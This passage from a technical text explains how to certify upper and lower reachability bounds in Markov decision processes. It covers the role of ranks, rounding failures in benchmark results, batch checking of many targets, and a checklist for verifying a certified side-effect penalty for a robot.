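| Upper, γ = 1 | A value | One update raises no value |
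| Lower, γ = 1 | A value and a rank | One update lowers no value, and the ranks are valid |
| Upper or lower, γ < 1 | A value | The same update test, without ranks |

(The last row follows from the one-update test for discounted values. Their own certificates are for γ = 1.)

The ranks are the whole numbers from the section on undiscounted reachability. Every non-target state with a positive value needs an action that does not lower the expected value and can lead to a state with a smaller rank.

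The glass model shows why lower bounds need ranks. Suppose a faulty program outputs a lower bound of 1 in all three states, which would mean that the robot can always get the glass back to "table". A broken glass stays broken whatever the robot does, so an update leaves its value at 1. The value for the shelf also stays at 1. The false bound therefore passes the update test, and a penalty based on it would show no loss of "table" when the robot breaks the glass.

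The ranks reveal the error because every action in the broken state leads back to that state, and a rank cannot be smaller than itself. A backward search from the target would also detect this error, because it would find no route from "broken" to "table". But only the ranks reveal the false value of 0.9 in the waiting state from the section on undiscounted reachability. A backward search would miss it, since the agent can reach the target from there.

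For γ below 1, the values alone are enough to check the bounds, because the one-update test proves both upper and lower bounds, as the section on discounted values showed. In the glass model at γ = 0.9, one update lowers the false value of 1 for a broken glass to 0.9, so the claim fails the test.

The existing checker can handle discounts through the added failure state. It still requires ranks, which a breadth-first search backwards through the permitted actions can compute.

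### How often certification succeeds

Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct in Isabelle. It uses exact fractions, so it rejects a vector even if only the last digit is wrong. In the two-decimal example, it would reject 0.73 because the exact update gives 0.729.

They tried to certify 447 benchmark problems, including some about expected rewards, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory each. The upper and lower bounds had to agree to within a relative difference of one in a million in every state. The published version, *Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), gives these counts:

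| Method | Valid | Invalid | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, ordinary rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| Interval iteration, safe rounding and smoothing | 338 | 44 | 65 |

Ordinary rounding produced more invalid certificates than valid ones. An invalid certificate leaves the reader without a proof, though the bounds may still be correct, since correct bounds can fail the update test. Safe rounding did not eliminate invalid certificates, probably because the program still converted the model's probabilities to the nearest number it could store.

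Smoothing replaces each value with a mixture of the old value and the updated one, weighted here at 5% and 95%. A vector passes the test for the mixture exactly when it passes the original test. The mixture keeps the values moving steadily in one direction, so small rounding errors are less likely to reverse a step. The first and last methods in the table succeed on different problems, and together they certified 396 of the 447.

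When γ < 1, the shift from the section on discounted values repairs invalid certificates. At the laboratory robot's discount, correcting for rounding errors this way moves the bounds by less than 10^−10, so the failures in the table matter mainly at γ = 1.

Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually hit the time limit above ten million. Exact policy iteration typically took up to twice as long as a run that produces no certificate, and smoothed interval iteration took 1.5 to 4 times as long. The verified checker took a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, much of it spent reading the files. The proof doesn't cover reading and writing these files or building the model from a higher-level description.

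The verified program can therefore handle larger models than certificates can. Kohlen and colleagues point out that certificates let developers keep improving the main program without redoing any proof. They also warn that a checker may always be slow, because it has to read the entire model.

### Certifying many targets

Relative reachability has one target per state. If certifying each target takes a minute, certifying every target of a model with 100,000 states would take about 69 days on one machine, or 17 hours on a hundred. With two vectors per target and eight bytes per number, the certificates would take up 160 gigabytes.

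Much of that time is avoidable, since a program that handles the targets separately builds and reads the same model 100,000 times. A batch checker would load it once. If the model has ten transitions per state, testing both vectors for every target takes 2 × 10^11 multiplications, or 200 seconds at the speed assumed in the section on cost. Even if exact fractions were a hundred times slower, the whole check would take less than six hours, which is less time than producing the vectors would take.

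A verdict may also need far fewer certificates. Suppose the cap is 0.0003, which allows total losses of at most 30 in this model. If an action permanently cuts off 500 states, each with a baseline reachability of at least 0.98, then certificates for 31 of them prove that the action exceeds the cap. The other targets can only add to the penalty, so the program can count them as zero. This takes about half an hour.

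Proving that an action stays below the cap is harder, because every target without a certificate might have a loss of nearly 1. Here one certificate has to cover many targets:

- A lower bound on the reachability of the baseline from the current state limits every loss at once. If the laboratory robot can step back with certainty, this reachability is 0.999976 and no loss exceeds 0.000024, which settles the case.
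- A list of states that includes the baseline and that no action can leave proves that every target outside the list has a loss of zero. If 90,000 targets lie outside, the remaining 10,000 take a week instead of 69 days.
- An upper bound on the baseline reachability of a set of targets limits the loss of each member.

Checking a random sample of targets is not enough. If 300 randomly chosen certificates all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the targets would fail. But failures within that 1% could leave an undetected penalty of 0.01, which is 33 times the cap.

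### A checklist for readers

Someone who receives a certified penalty from another group can go through these points:

1. Confirm that the checker read the model described in the report. Compare some of its transitions with the description, especially those that repair damage or make it permanent.
2. Find the baseline, the discount factor, the length of a step and the weights of the targets. Check that reachability counts only the first arrival.
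3. For a claim that the penalty is below a cap, look for upper bounds from the baseline state and lower bounds from the current state. For a claim that it is above the cap, look for the reverse.
4. Account for every target. Each needs its own certificate, a shared one that covers it, or the worst possible value in the sum.
5. At γ = 1, make sure that the lower bounds come with ranks.
6. If the probabilities are ranges, ask whether the checker used the best-case update for upper bounds and the worst-case update for lower bounds. The published checker handles only exact probabilities.
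7. Check that the subtraction and the final sum use exact fractions or safe rounding. The published checker certifies single values, so the penalty needs a further small program.
8. Run the checker again on your own computer. For the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues, the public package *Artifact: Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) contains the checker and the Isabelle proofs behind it.
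9. Ask which steps nobody has verified, and whether a second program written by other people gives the same model and the same verdict.
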